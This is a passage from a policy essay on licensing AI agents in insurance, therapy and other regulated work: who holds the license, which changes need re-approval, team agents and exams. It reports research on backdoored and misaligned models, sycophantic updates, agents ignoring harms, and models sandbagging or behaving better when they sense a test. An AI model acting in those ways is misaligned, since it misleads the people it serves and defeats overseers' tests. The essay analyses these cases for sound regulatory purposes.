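The main weakness of licensing the operator is that revocation may be too severe a penalty to use. If an insurer has one license for its whole business, a regulator probably won't revoke it over a bad claims agent, because that would also stop the insurer's human adjusters from working and leave its policyholders stranded. A fine is more likely, and a large insurer may treat fines as a cost of doing business. A startup whose only product was the agent would be much more exposed. A separate license for the AI service, still in the operator's name, would give the regulator a license it could realistically revoke.

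### A human professional who answers for the agent

State legislatures faced a simpler version of this problem more than a decade ago, when insurers began using software to settle claims for lost and broken phones. North Carolina passed a law on it in 2011, and Florida and Utah followed in 2012. All three let a computer system process a claim to its final resolution, as long as a licensed human has certified the system.

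*Portable electronics insurance claims; exemption; licensure restriction* (2023), a section of the Florida Statutes, lets an employee without an adjuster's license take a customer's report of a broken phone and enter the details into an "automated claims adjudication system", which calculates the payment and resolves the claim. The employee must work for a licensed business or its affiliate, and one licensed adjuster or agent may supervise at most 25 such employees. The system must comply with the state's rules on paying claims. A licensed independent adjuster who is an officer of a licensed business must certify that the system meets the section's requirements.

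The last condition is the most useful one for AI agents. An ordinary adjuster might notice that the software was denying valid claims but have no power to stop it. An officer is more likely to have that power, can't easily blame a distant head office, and has a personal license to lose.

The Utah Code's *Portable electronics adjusting* (2026) and the North Carolina General Statutes' *Claims handling for portable consumer electronic devices* have the same certification requirement. North Carolina adds two limits. An unlicensed employee may process a claim but may not exercise any discretion over the outcome. And if the policy also covers other property lost with the phone, such as a coat stolen at the same time, whoever adjusts the total loss must have an adjuster's license.

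These laws would need several changes before they could govern a modern claims agent:

- They cover "preprogrammed" systems. A language model's developer trains it instead of writing out its responses in advance, so an insurer might have trouble showing that an agent built on one qualifies.
- They assume that a person operates the system. Only licensed people and supervised employees may use it, which leaves little room for an agent that talks to the customer directly.
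- The limit of 25 counts people. An insurer with 200 employees entering claims needs eight supervisors. If one agent replaced all 200, there would be no employees to count, and the limit would no longer require any supervisors.
- Florida's and North Carolina's sections specify no accuracy test for the certifying officer to run, no expiry date for the certificate and no duty to send it to the state.

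The lack of a test matters less for phone insurance claims than it would for home insurance claims. A phone claim involves a small sum and a short list of questions, so an officer can reasonably understand what the system does. Deciding whether a pipe burst or leaked slowly takes more judgment, and an officer who certified an agent for that work without testing it would have little evidence that the agent could do it.

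FINRA applied a similar idea to trading software. In 2016 it adopted a rule, effective January 2017, that requires people at member firms to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm. The people who supervise that work day to day must also register, and registration includes passing an exam. The rule doesn't cover every programmer who works on the code. FINRA wants each firm to have someone who understands both the trading strategy and the software and who is personally answerable to FINRA. The Florida certifier approves a finished system, whereas FINRA's rule covers the people who build a system or later change it significantly. An equivalent rule for insurance might require whoever writes a claims agent's prompt to have an adjuster's license.

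#### Requiring a human to review each decision

Other measures would involve a person in individual decisions. Texas's insurance department expects human review when insurers use AI, though insurers can resist an expectation more easily than a statute. Florida's HB 527 would have required a qualified human to make any decision to deny an insurance claim, but it died in the state senate in March 2026.

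California's SB 903 would have gone further in psychotherapy. According to Nonalgorithmic, unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the work, the final version barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, having therapeutic conversations with patients, producing assessments or treatment plans, detecting emotions or mental states, and carrying out triage or screening. AI could have scored a standard questionnaire on its own and sent the result to a professional, but not decided what the score meant for the patient. It could also have talked with patients unsupervised if the FDA had authorized it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. An employer that required its therapists to use a tool would have been responsible for how it deployed the tool.

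The bill's author, Steve Padilla, argued that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself", according to the Office of Senator Padilla. The bill's sponsors had an economic interest in that principle. They included the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade group, complained in August that the bill would create "a clinician bottleneck" for intake and screening when behavioral health workers were already scarce. Legislators then amended the bill and passed it by 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

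Human review depends on the reviewer having enough time and knowledge. If an agent proposed 400 denials a day and one adjuster had to approve them all in eight hours, each would get 72 seconds. At five minutes each, the work would take more than 33 hours a day, so the insurer would need five adjusters, but it could save money by hiring only one. Padilla's office also supports its case for guardrails with a survey in which 80 percent of the American Psychiatric Association's responding members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. That finding is also a reason to doubt how well those professionals would supervise AI.

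Ezekiel Emanuel, one of Bergman's co-authors, makes a more basic objection. Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) reports that he expects autonomous AI to become better than clinicians at gathering information, diagnosing and recommending treatment. Human oversight could then make the results worse, because a clinician would sometimes overrule a correct answer. This is a forecast, and whether oversight helps will probably vary by task. A state could measure, for each task, how often reviewers' changes improved the result, and drop the oversight requirement where most of them didn't.

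Emanuel's objection applies much less to the Florida type of certification, since the certifying officer doesn't handle individual claims. Accountability requires that a person can stop the agent, even if they don't approve every decision. The medical director in Cicero's bill may have little reason to stop it. According to Nonalgorithmic, version 2.1 frees that physician from "per-se professional liability" for what the AI produces. The phrase suggests that a patient couldn't hold the director liable just for having the title, though the director might still be liable for personal negligence.

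### The developer

In the water damage example, if a new version of the model caused the wrong denials, the insurer could go back to an older version or add a warning to the prompt. Only the developer could repair the new version. Dozens of other insurers might be using it, and only the developer could protect all their customers at once. Large developers also have far more money than a small collection agency or a rural clinic.

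In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a broader case for regulating developers. They argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, such as those that spend more than some amount on AI research. The usual alternatives are to regulate each model above a certain size or each particular use. A company's security, testing and internal decisions affect all of its models, including unreleased ones, so a regulator that looks at the company may notice problems that it would miss by looking at one product.

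Ball and Ramakrishnan worry mainly about very large dangers from frontier AI, and their approach applies only partly to occupational licenses. A regulator could learn from a developer whether it tests new versions carefully and warns operators about known faults, but not whether an insurer in Ohio had told its agent to be suspicious of burst-pipe claims. The developer usually doesn't know that, and may have promised its business customers not to look.

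Revocation would be even harder to use against a developer than against an insurer. If a company's models ran half of a state's claims lines and clinics, revoking its license over a fault in one might force all of those to stop on the same day. A developer that has published a model's weights can't update or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, so its license would give the state little control over agents already running.

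### Comparing the four holders

This table again uses the 400 wrongly denied claims as its example. "The operator" is the insurer, and "the professional" is an adjuster who certified the agent or reviewed its denials.

| License holder | Who would pay the $2 million | What the holder could fix | What the holder would lose with the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The insurer, unless the law made the agent separately liable | Nothing without the insurer or developer | Nothing, though the insurer would lose the use of it |
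| The operator | The insurer | The prompt, tools, data and permissions; it could also change models or turn the agent off | The right to run the agent, or its whole business if it had only one license |
| The professional | Usually the insurer, since few adjusters have $2 million | Individual denials, and the agent itself if the adjuster was senior enough | Their career |
| The developer | The developer, if the model was at fault | The model's weights and how it tests new versions | All its customers in the licensed occupation |

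The operator is the best default license holder. It can stop the harm fastest, it is usually able to pay, and state agencies already know how to license companies. Florida's rule adds a named officer with a career at stake, which the operator's license lacks. The operator could handle the developer's part with a contract that requires notice of new versions and compensation for faults in the model. A large insurer could probably get those terms, but a small clinic probably couldn't, so the state might have to impose them for widely used models.

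Sometimes an agent's real operator is its vendor rather than the company using it. A rural clinic might buy a finished diagnostic agent with a prompt it can't see and settings it can't change. If the clinic had to hold the license, the burden would fall on a party that could do little except turn the agent off. The vendor configures the agent, so it should hold the license, and the clinic should answer for how it uses the product. A brief the AMA released in October 2026 divides responsibility in roughly this way. According to Nonalgorithmic, the brief assigns accountability by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Developers answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment that they can "meaningfully exercise".

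### Could the license protect the operator from lawsuits?

A license doesn't normally protect anyone from being sued. A patient can sue a licensed surgeon for malpractice, and can usually also sue the hospital that employs the surgeon. But giving the license to the agent could change this in a few ways.

The most direct option is to make the agent a legal person with its own assets, a possibility Hadfield and Koh raise. If the claims agent had $500,000 and was solely liable for the $2 million, each of the 400 customers would get $1,250 instead of $5,000. The insurer would have a reason to keep the agent's account small by regularly moving the profits elsewhere. Companies can already do something like this with subsidiaries, which is one reason regulators ask for bonds, insurance and minimum capital. A legislature that made agents liable for their own mistakes would need similar requirements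 that increased as an agent took on more customers.

An operator might also argue that a licensed agent is an independent professional. Some American hospitals avoid liability for mistakes by doctors who work as independent contractors, although courts often reject this defense when the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital. A hospital could try the same defense for an AI system that the state had examined and licensed in the system's own name. The comparison is poor, because contractors have their own malpractice insurance and make their own decisions, while the hospital may have chosen the agent's tools and permissions. A court might still accept the defense if the statute called the agent a "provider" and didn't mention the operator.

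Bressman's proposal would shift liability from hospitals and clinicians to developers as the AI gained autonomy. A hospital would therefore have a financial reason to prefer the more autonomous version of an agent, even if it doubted the agent was ready. A hospital that controls the prompt and permissions should remain liable for them at every level of autonomy.

Cicero's bill avoids some of these problems by licensing a company, and it makes lawsuits easier in one respect. Under the bill, "a provider–patient relationship exists" when the service treats a patient who relies on it. Malpractice plaintiffs generally have to prove such a relationship, and a company without a license might claim that it had only supplied information. Other clauses protect against lawsuits, such as those that cap some damages during the trial period and limit the medical director's liability. The bill also prevents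 other licensing boards from restricting reliance on these services. If a medical board concluded that doctors were trusting a licensed AI service too much, it presumably couldn't order them to stop.

A legislature could prevent most of this by stating that a license does not reduce the liability of anyone who configures, sells or controls the agent. Utah's draft bill comes close by banning waivers of malpractice liability. Such a clause wouldn't settle how the insurer and the developer should divide the $2 million when a vague prompt and an error-prone new model both contributed to the denials, but the customers could be paid before the two companies agreed on the split.

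## Defining what the license covers and which changes need new approval

A human adjuster's license names one person, and it clearly still belongs to that person after they forget things, take courses or get a new manager. An insurer licensed to run a claims agent has to describe the agent. Under a very narrow description, rewording one instruction would create an agent that the state had never approved, while under a very broad one, the insurer could replace every part of the agent and keep the license.

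### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs*, by two law professors and a philosopher (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), gives the fullest account of this problem. In its hypothetical example, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because one or more of the agents used a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one chose that network or how many there were originally.

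Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why such counts are difficult. Copies of one model may work as a unit or separately. A team may mix models from several companies. An agent may get new weights, a new prompt and new memories one at a time until nothing original remains. Many agents exist only for the length of a task. Someone who copies an agent may copy only its weights, or its prompt and conversation as well. Since nobody can read an agent's goals from its weights, an observer has to guess them from its behavior.

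A licensing office can ignore some of this. If an insurer's agent is handling 300 calls at once, all 300 copies have the same configuration, so one set of test results and one license can cover them all. Where volume matters, as in setting the size of a bond, claims are easier to count than agents. Gradual replacement is harder to ignore, because the office needs to know whether the agent now answering the phone is similar enough to the one it tested for the test results to still apply.

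Arbel and colleagues would give agents a legal identity through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AIs would run. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it had a secure digital certificate. The AI in charge could issue narrower credentials to other AIs, letting one inspect network settings, for example, and another spend up to $100.

A national registry would record each A-corp's owners, the public keys that verify its credentials and, if lawmakers wanted, the limits on each key. One key might be limited to commitments of up to $10,000 in one market until a set date. A bank could check the credential in milliseconds and refuse any transaction outside those limits.

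Arbel and colleagues think registration should eventually be compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and that businesses should have to check the agents' credentials. They doubt that the market would achieve this by itself, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, some agents will give false identities, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. A lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

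The registry could enforce the simplest terms of a license. If a state had approved a claims agent for settlements of up to $5,000, the insurer's bank could reject a payment of $6,000. But a credential that proves an agent's authority doesn't prove that it is competent, so this is registration in the sense used for Minnesota's debt collectors, with much better technology. An A-corp is also designed to persist after its owners have replaced every AI inside it, so a license attached to the A-corp would pass from an agent that the state had tested to one that it hadn't.

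The proposal also gives owners limited liability by default, so an agent with $500,000 could again be unable to cover $2 million in wrongly denied claims. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little capital. They also predict that A-corps will come to behave coherently, because those that hand control to AIs with conflicting goals will go broke. That prediction is a guess about a market that doesn't exist yet. A licensing office could use the registry to trace owners and enforce spending limits without relying on the prediction, but the office would still need its own definition of the licensed agent.

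### Four possible definitions

The strictest license would cover an exact version. The insurer would file every part of the agent's configuration, and any difference would need new approval. As long as the insurer was honest, the regulator would know that the test results described the agent in use. But the insurer would have to ask permission to correct a spelling mistake or, more seriously, to repair a dangerous fault. An agent can also get worse without changing, because building costs rise, fraudsters learn which claims it accepts, or a hurricane produces claims unlike any in the test.

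A looser license would list the same parts of the configuration and set a permitted range of changes for each. The insurer might be allowed to reword the greeting but not the instructions on coverage, and to install a newer model only if it passed an agreed test. This would let routine maintenance continue and let the regulator focus on the parts most likely to cause harm. But someone has to predict which changes are harmless, and such predictions are often wrong for language models. Several changes that are each within range can also cause harm in combination.

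The license could instead define a task and set performance limits, regardless of what is inside the agent. It might let the agent settle home claims up to $5,000 as long as it wrongly denied no more than 2 percent of valid claims. Of the four options, this is the closest to a human license, and it would eventually catch a decline in performance from any cause, including a hurricane. But it can't catch a fault that nobody measures, and customers will already have lost money by the time the error rate has risen.

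The regulator could also approve the operator's process for managing changes. It would examine who at the insurer reviews a change, which tests they run, who can veto it and what records they keep. The insurer would then make most decisions. This may be the only practical arrangement for an operator that adjusts its agents every week. The risk is that the insurer will classify too many changes as minor, because doing so usually saves it time and money.

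### Small changes that altered behavior

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

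OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked good separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update also did well in testing, with generally good results in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users seemed to like the new version. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring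 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

None of the four definitions would have been certain to stop this update. A license for an exact version would have forced a review, but a regulator using similar tests might well have approved the update too. A license with performance limits would have caught it only if those limits had covered sycophancy. A license for the developer's process might not have stopped it either, because OpenAI already had several kinds of test and expert reviewers, and its managers overruled the people who noticed something off. A license that named only "GPT-4o" would have been useless, because OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in about a year.

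The prompt edit OpenAI made on Sunday night to fix the fault was also a change to the configuration. If the law had required prior approval for every prompt edit, OpenAI would have had to either break it or leave the fault in place until an official was available to approve the fix. A license should let the operator immediately restore an approved version or reduce what the agent can do, and report the change afterwards.

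A change in instructions can be enough by itself to make an agent behave harmfully. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, began producing antisemitic replies and praising Hitler, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI removed and varied instructions to find the cause, and identified three passages. One told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it copied the hatred in the posts around it. These instructions were active for 16 hours.

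A rule requiring approval for prompt edits might have missed this change. xAI blamed an update to other code, which had unexpectedly added old instructions to what the model received. News coverage had focused for several days on changes that xAI made openly. Fortune (2025), for example, quoted new instructions telling Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If xAI's account is right, nobody there had decided to make this change to the prompt, so nobody would have known to report it. The license should cover all the text the model receives when it runs, including anything other software inserts, not just the file the operator calls its prompt.

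Fine-tuning on narrow material can have surprisingly broad effects. The insecure-code model that Hadfield and Koh mention comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, whereas the original model gave none. The broad effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, so it would have passed a test that didn't include the trigger.

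An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its own past claims is also training it on narrow material. The result may be good, but the insurer can't infer that from how little it changed the model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has considered how to judge whether a modified model is different enough to count as new. An official could compare the two models' capabilities or individual answers, or use proxies based on how someone altered the model. Proxies take less work, but the insecure-code model would probably have counted as a minor variation under one based on the amount of retraining.

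### How existing rules handle changes

The FDA has come closest to licensing a configuration with permitted ranges. A company must generally return to the FDA before making a change that affects a medical device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, this could mean a new application with each significant retraining. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) therefore lets a company ask for approval of later changes along with the device. The plan has three parts:

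- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version keeps this structure. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without another application. A company that releases a retrained model after it misses its pass mark has departed from the plan. The FDA says that such a departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines and can lead to seizure or an injunction.

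The guidance is not binding, though a statute provides the authority behind it. Its main limitation for AI agents is that a plan must be specific. In a 2024 draft covering all medical devices, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA asked for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated." A hospital that rents its model from a developer can't describe what the developer will release next. The hospital could describe the test any new model would have to pass, but the FDA might not consider that specific enough.

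The European Union's AI Act uses a more general test for which changes need new approval. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to *Recital 128* (European Commission), this means a change that may affect the system's compliance or a change in its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, the resulting changes are exempt if the company determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This exception works much like the FDA's plan.

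The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how uncertain the general test is. Its paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hiring system approved for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer starts using it to decide promotions for existing staff, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the employer only lowers the shortlist cut-off using a setting the vendor provided, if it retrains the system on the past year's applications, or if the vendor swaps in a newer underlying model that noticeably changes the system's accuracy. Much depends on what the first assessment anticipated, so a vendor has a reason to describe the system as broadly as it can.

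CERRE finds the Act even harder to apply to general-purpose agents, which may have no earlier assessment to compare the changed agent with. If a company adds tools and planning to an office assistant, the assistant might begin doing high-risk work that nobody assigned. The Act makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible for the result, but here the new purpose would come from the agent's own actions. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules won't apply until late 2027 or 2028. They probably wouldn't cover a home insurance agent anyway, since the insurance uses the Act lists as high-risk are pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

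UN Regulation No. 156 requires car makers to have a certified system for managing software updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the vehicle type needed approval for, such as steering or brakes. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority. Software that matters for approval can carry an identification number, which an inspector can read through a standard port in the car. The manufacturer must change this number if an update leads to a new or extended approval.

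A minor software fix does not have to change the number, so two cars with the same number may run slightly different code. The number identifies the approval covering the software, and the manufacturer keeps a register of the exact versions under each number. This combines an approved process with a short label that outsiders can check. It relies on the manufacturer to recognize which updates matter, which is probably easier for changes to brake software than for changes to an agent's prompt.

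India's rules for retail trading algorithms are stricter about changes. A February 2025 circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India requires brokers to get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to ordinary investors, and again for any modification. Every order from an algorithm carries an identifier issued by the exchange. If users can't see or reproduce an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever the logic changes. Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if the algorithms send orders faster than a set rate.

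These rules come close to licensing an exact version, and they suit conventional trading programs, whose logic someone wrote down. An AI agent's logic is partly in its model's weights, which the broker may never see. If a developer updated the model, the broker could still sincerely report that it had changed nothing.

### Seven changes to one claims agent

Suppose that Ohio licenses an insurer to run an agent that settles home insurance claims of up to $5,000. The agent gets 1,000 valid claims a month and wrongly denies 20 of them, or 2 percent. Over the next year, the insurer makes seven changes:

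1. It moves to the developer's new model version.
2. It adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to ask for evidence that damage was sudden.
3. It gives the agent a tool for sending payments directly, which a clerk used to do.
4. It raises the limit to $10,000.
5. It starts using the agent in Indiana.
6. It replaces the policy documents that the agent consults, because the new policies also cover slow leaks.
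7. It lets the agent remember customers from one claim to the next.

Whether a change needs new approval depends on the license's terms. In the table below, the configuration license allows prompt edits that don't concern coverage or evidence, as well as new models and policy documents that pass an agreed test. The task license covers home claims up to $5,000 in Ohio and requires wrongful denials to stay at or below 2 percent. The process license lets the insurer judge changes to the agent but not expand its own authority.

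| Change | Exact version | Configuration with ranges | Task with performance limits | Operator's process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | New approval | Allowed if it passes the agreed test | Allowed while errors stay within the limit | Insurer tests and decides |
| Prompt edit | New approval | New approval, because it concerns evidence | Allowed while errors stay within the limit | Insurer tests and decides |
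| Payment tool | New approval | New approval | Allowed while errors stay within the limit | Insurer tests and decides |
| Higher limit | New approval | New approval | New approval | New approval |
| New state | New approval | New approval | New approval | New approval |
| New policy documents | New approval | Allowed if the agent passes the agreed test | Allowed while errors stay within the limit | Insurer tests and decides |
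| Added memory | New approval | New approval | Allowed while errors stay within the limit | Insurer tests and decides |

The insurer would need seven approvals if the license covered the exact version, five if it covered the configuration, and two under each of the other definitions. If every approval took the 120 days that the ALEC draft allows for a first application, seven in a row would take 840 days and five would take 600, although the insurer made the changes within one year. A state that licensed the exact version or the configuration would need a faster procedure for amendments, or would have to let the insurer submit several changes together.

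All four definitions agree about the higher limit and the new state, which both give the agent more authority. Indiana would normally require its own license anyway. It has its own rules on handling claims, and an agent that fully complies with Ohio's rules could break Indiana's without any change to its configuration.

The prompt edit best shows how the licenses differ. A claims manager might write the harmless-sounding new line in five minutes. Suppose it makes the agent reject customers who have no photographs from before the leak, and wrongful denials rise from 20 a month to 60. Under the task license, the insurer would be in breach, but if it audited its results every three months, up to 120 additional customers could be wrongly denied before anyone noticed. The configuration license would require approval before the edit took effect. The insurer's own process might also catch the problem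 if someone tested the edit on past claims.

The payment tool exposes a different gap in the task license. The agent might still judge claims as well as before, so its rate of wrongful denials would stay at 2 percent. But a fraudster who could talk it into sending $5,000 to the wrong account would no longer have to get past a clerk. A performance limit for denials doesn't cover theft, so the insurer would need a separate limit for it. Requiring approval for any new tool that moves money would be easier.

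The policy documents show how strict approval can cause harm. From the day the new policies take effect, customers with slow leaks have valid claims. If the insurer had to wait 120 days before giving its agent the new documents, the agent would keep denying those claims under the old policies. The insurer could send all leak claims to human adjusters in the meantime, but it might not have enough adjusters.

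If the agent remembers its customers, a license can't cover an exact version of it, because every call changes what it knows and no official could approve each new memory. The license would instead have to cover the rules for memory, such as what the agent may store, for how long, and whether a past complaint may influence a new claim. The EU's exception for systems that continue to learn takes the same approach, requiring the company to settle in advance how the system may adapt.

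A good license would probably combine parts of all four. The state would set the task, the amount, the territory and the error limits, and it would approve new tools for moving money and any change to the rules for memory. For other changes, the insurer would run an agreed test and keep a record, without waiting for official approval. The insurer could always return to an approved version or lower the agent's limit.

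The test should cover the whole agent with all its pending changes, because GPT-4o's improvements had each looked fine on their own. It should also compare the agent with the version the state originally licensed. If each version were compared only with the one before it and could add half a percentage point to the rate of wrongful denials, seven changes could raise that rate from 2 to 5.5 percent without any single change failing. A small insurer would feel the expense of these tests more than a large one.

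### Teams of agents

The definitions so far assume a single agent. Allianz's system for spoiled-food claims has seven, and licensing each one separately would reveal little about how they behave together.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one experiment, the agents had to write software that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were given two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching the first goal meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide which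 goal to sacrifice.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

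A regulator couldn't have predicted this by testing the agents individually, or even by testing a team on another task. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models in this experiment, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers accounted for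 whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

This evidence is only suggestive. These behaviors were correlated with the gap, but they explained it much less well for the recommender. Another AI model labeled the behaviors after learning how each run had turned out, although it had to support every label with a quotation. All the models came from Anthropic, every team used a single model, and the researchers deliberately chose conflicting goals. Insurers' goals also conflict, since paying valid claims costs money.

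Teams still fell short when agents reviewed one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, though with Claude Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap on the recommender. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, also improved teams that wrote consulting proposals with Claude Opus 4.1.

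It makes sense to license the whole group of agents that produces a regulated decision. The licensed configuration would then include each agent's role, which agents can communicate, and which one can stop a payment. Adding an eighth agent to Allianz's seven would change the licensed system, even if the state had already approved that agent for other work. A state could also require a safety lead, but it should test whether one helps with insurance claims before relying on it, because the strongest evidence comes from agents writing software.

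Groups of AI systems from different companies are harder to license as a unit. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward afterwards. Suppose the first vendor recalibrates its ratings under a plan the regulator has approved, making them more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then work worse, because its maker tested it with the old ratings. The alarm system's own configuration hasn't changed, so even a license for that exact version would remain valid.

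The hospital is the only party that uses all four systems, so it should have to test them together. It can do that only if it knows about the recalibration. A license for the first system could require the vendor to warn its customers before each such update. This would take the vendor little effort and give the hospital time to adjust the alarms.

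## Testing an agent before it is licensed

People usually enter a licensed occupation by passing an exam, working under supervision, or both. Brokers mainly take exams, while doctors take exams and then spend years treating patients under other doctors. Bressman and Bergman would each put medical agents through both stages.

An exam gives every candidate the same questions, so a regulator can compare candidates fairly. It can also include situations too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a forged plumber's report or a caller who mentions suicide, but someone has to think of them in advance. Supervised practice also tests the agent on situations the exam left out, such as callers who contradict themselves and photographs too blurry to read. It is slower, and a rare but serious error may not occur during the supervised period.

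Human applicants also learn from both stages. Candidates study for the exam, and trainees learn from being corrected. Some of the best evidence that an exam can affect later conduct comes from American investment advisers.

### An exam with more ethics questions

*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) examines a qualification exam for investment advisers. According to MIT Sloan, FINRA administers the exam and an association of state securities regulators designs it. In 2010 the exam shifted some of its coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. Someone who qualified in 2009 therefore had to know more about an adviser's duties to clients than someone who qualified in 2011.

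The researchers compared advisers who had the same employer, in the same location and the same year, because the two groups might otherwise have worked for different firms or in places with different clients. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019). Advisers who had passed the older exam, which had more rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one.

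Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the older exam appears to have changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, and that neither teaching advisers more rules nor letting a different sort of person into the occupation is enough to explain its effect. Advisers who took the older exam were also more likely to leave employers during a scandal, and such departures predicted further scandals. Sutherland suggests that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and makes misconduct more psychologically uncomfortable.

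The study was not a randomized experiment, and the advisers who took the older exam had qualified earlier, so they probably differed from colleagues in the same office in age and experience. It compares two versions of an exam, so it can't show how advisers would behave with no exam. Still, it gives regulators a good reason to care about what an exam covers.

### Could an exam change a model?

A claims agent that answers 200 ethics questions is the same agent afterwards if its weights stay fixed and it keeps no memory of the questions. The closest counterpart to an adviser's studying is the training a developer does to prepare the model. If a state announced an exam with many ethics questions, developers might train their models for it, and that training could affect how the models behave elsewhere. The insecure-code experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that narrow training can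 have broad effects, although the effects it found were harmful.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained o3, an OpenAI model, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They tested it in 26 situations unlike its training, looking for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent before the training to 0.4 percent after it.

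The training may have changed the model's view of acceptable conduct, because its behavior also improved in situations that the training hadn't covered. But the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that it was being tested, and the researchers found that it behaved better when it believed this. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognizing the tests.

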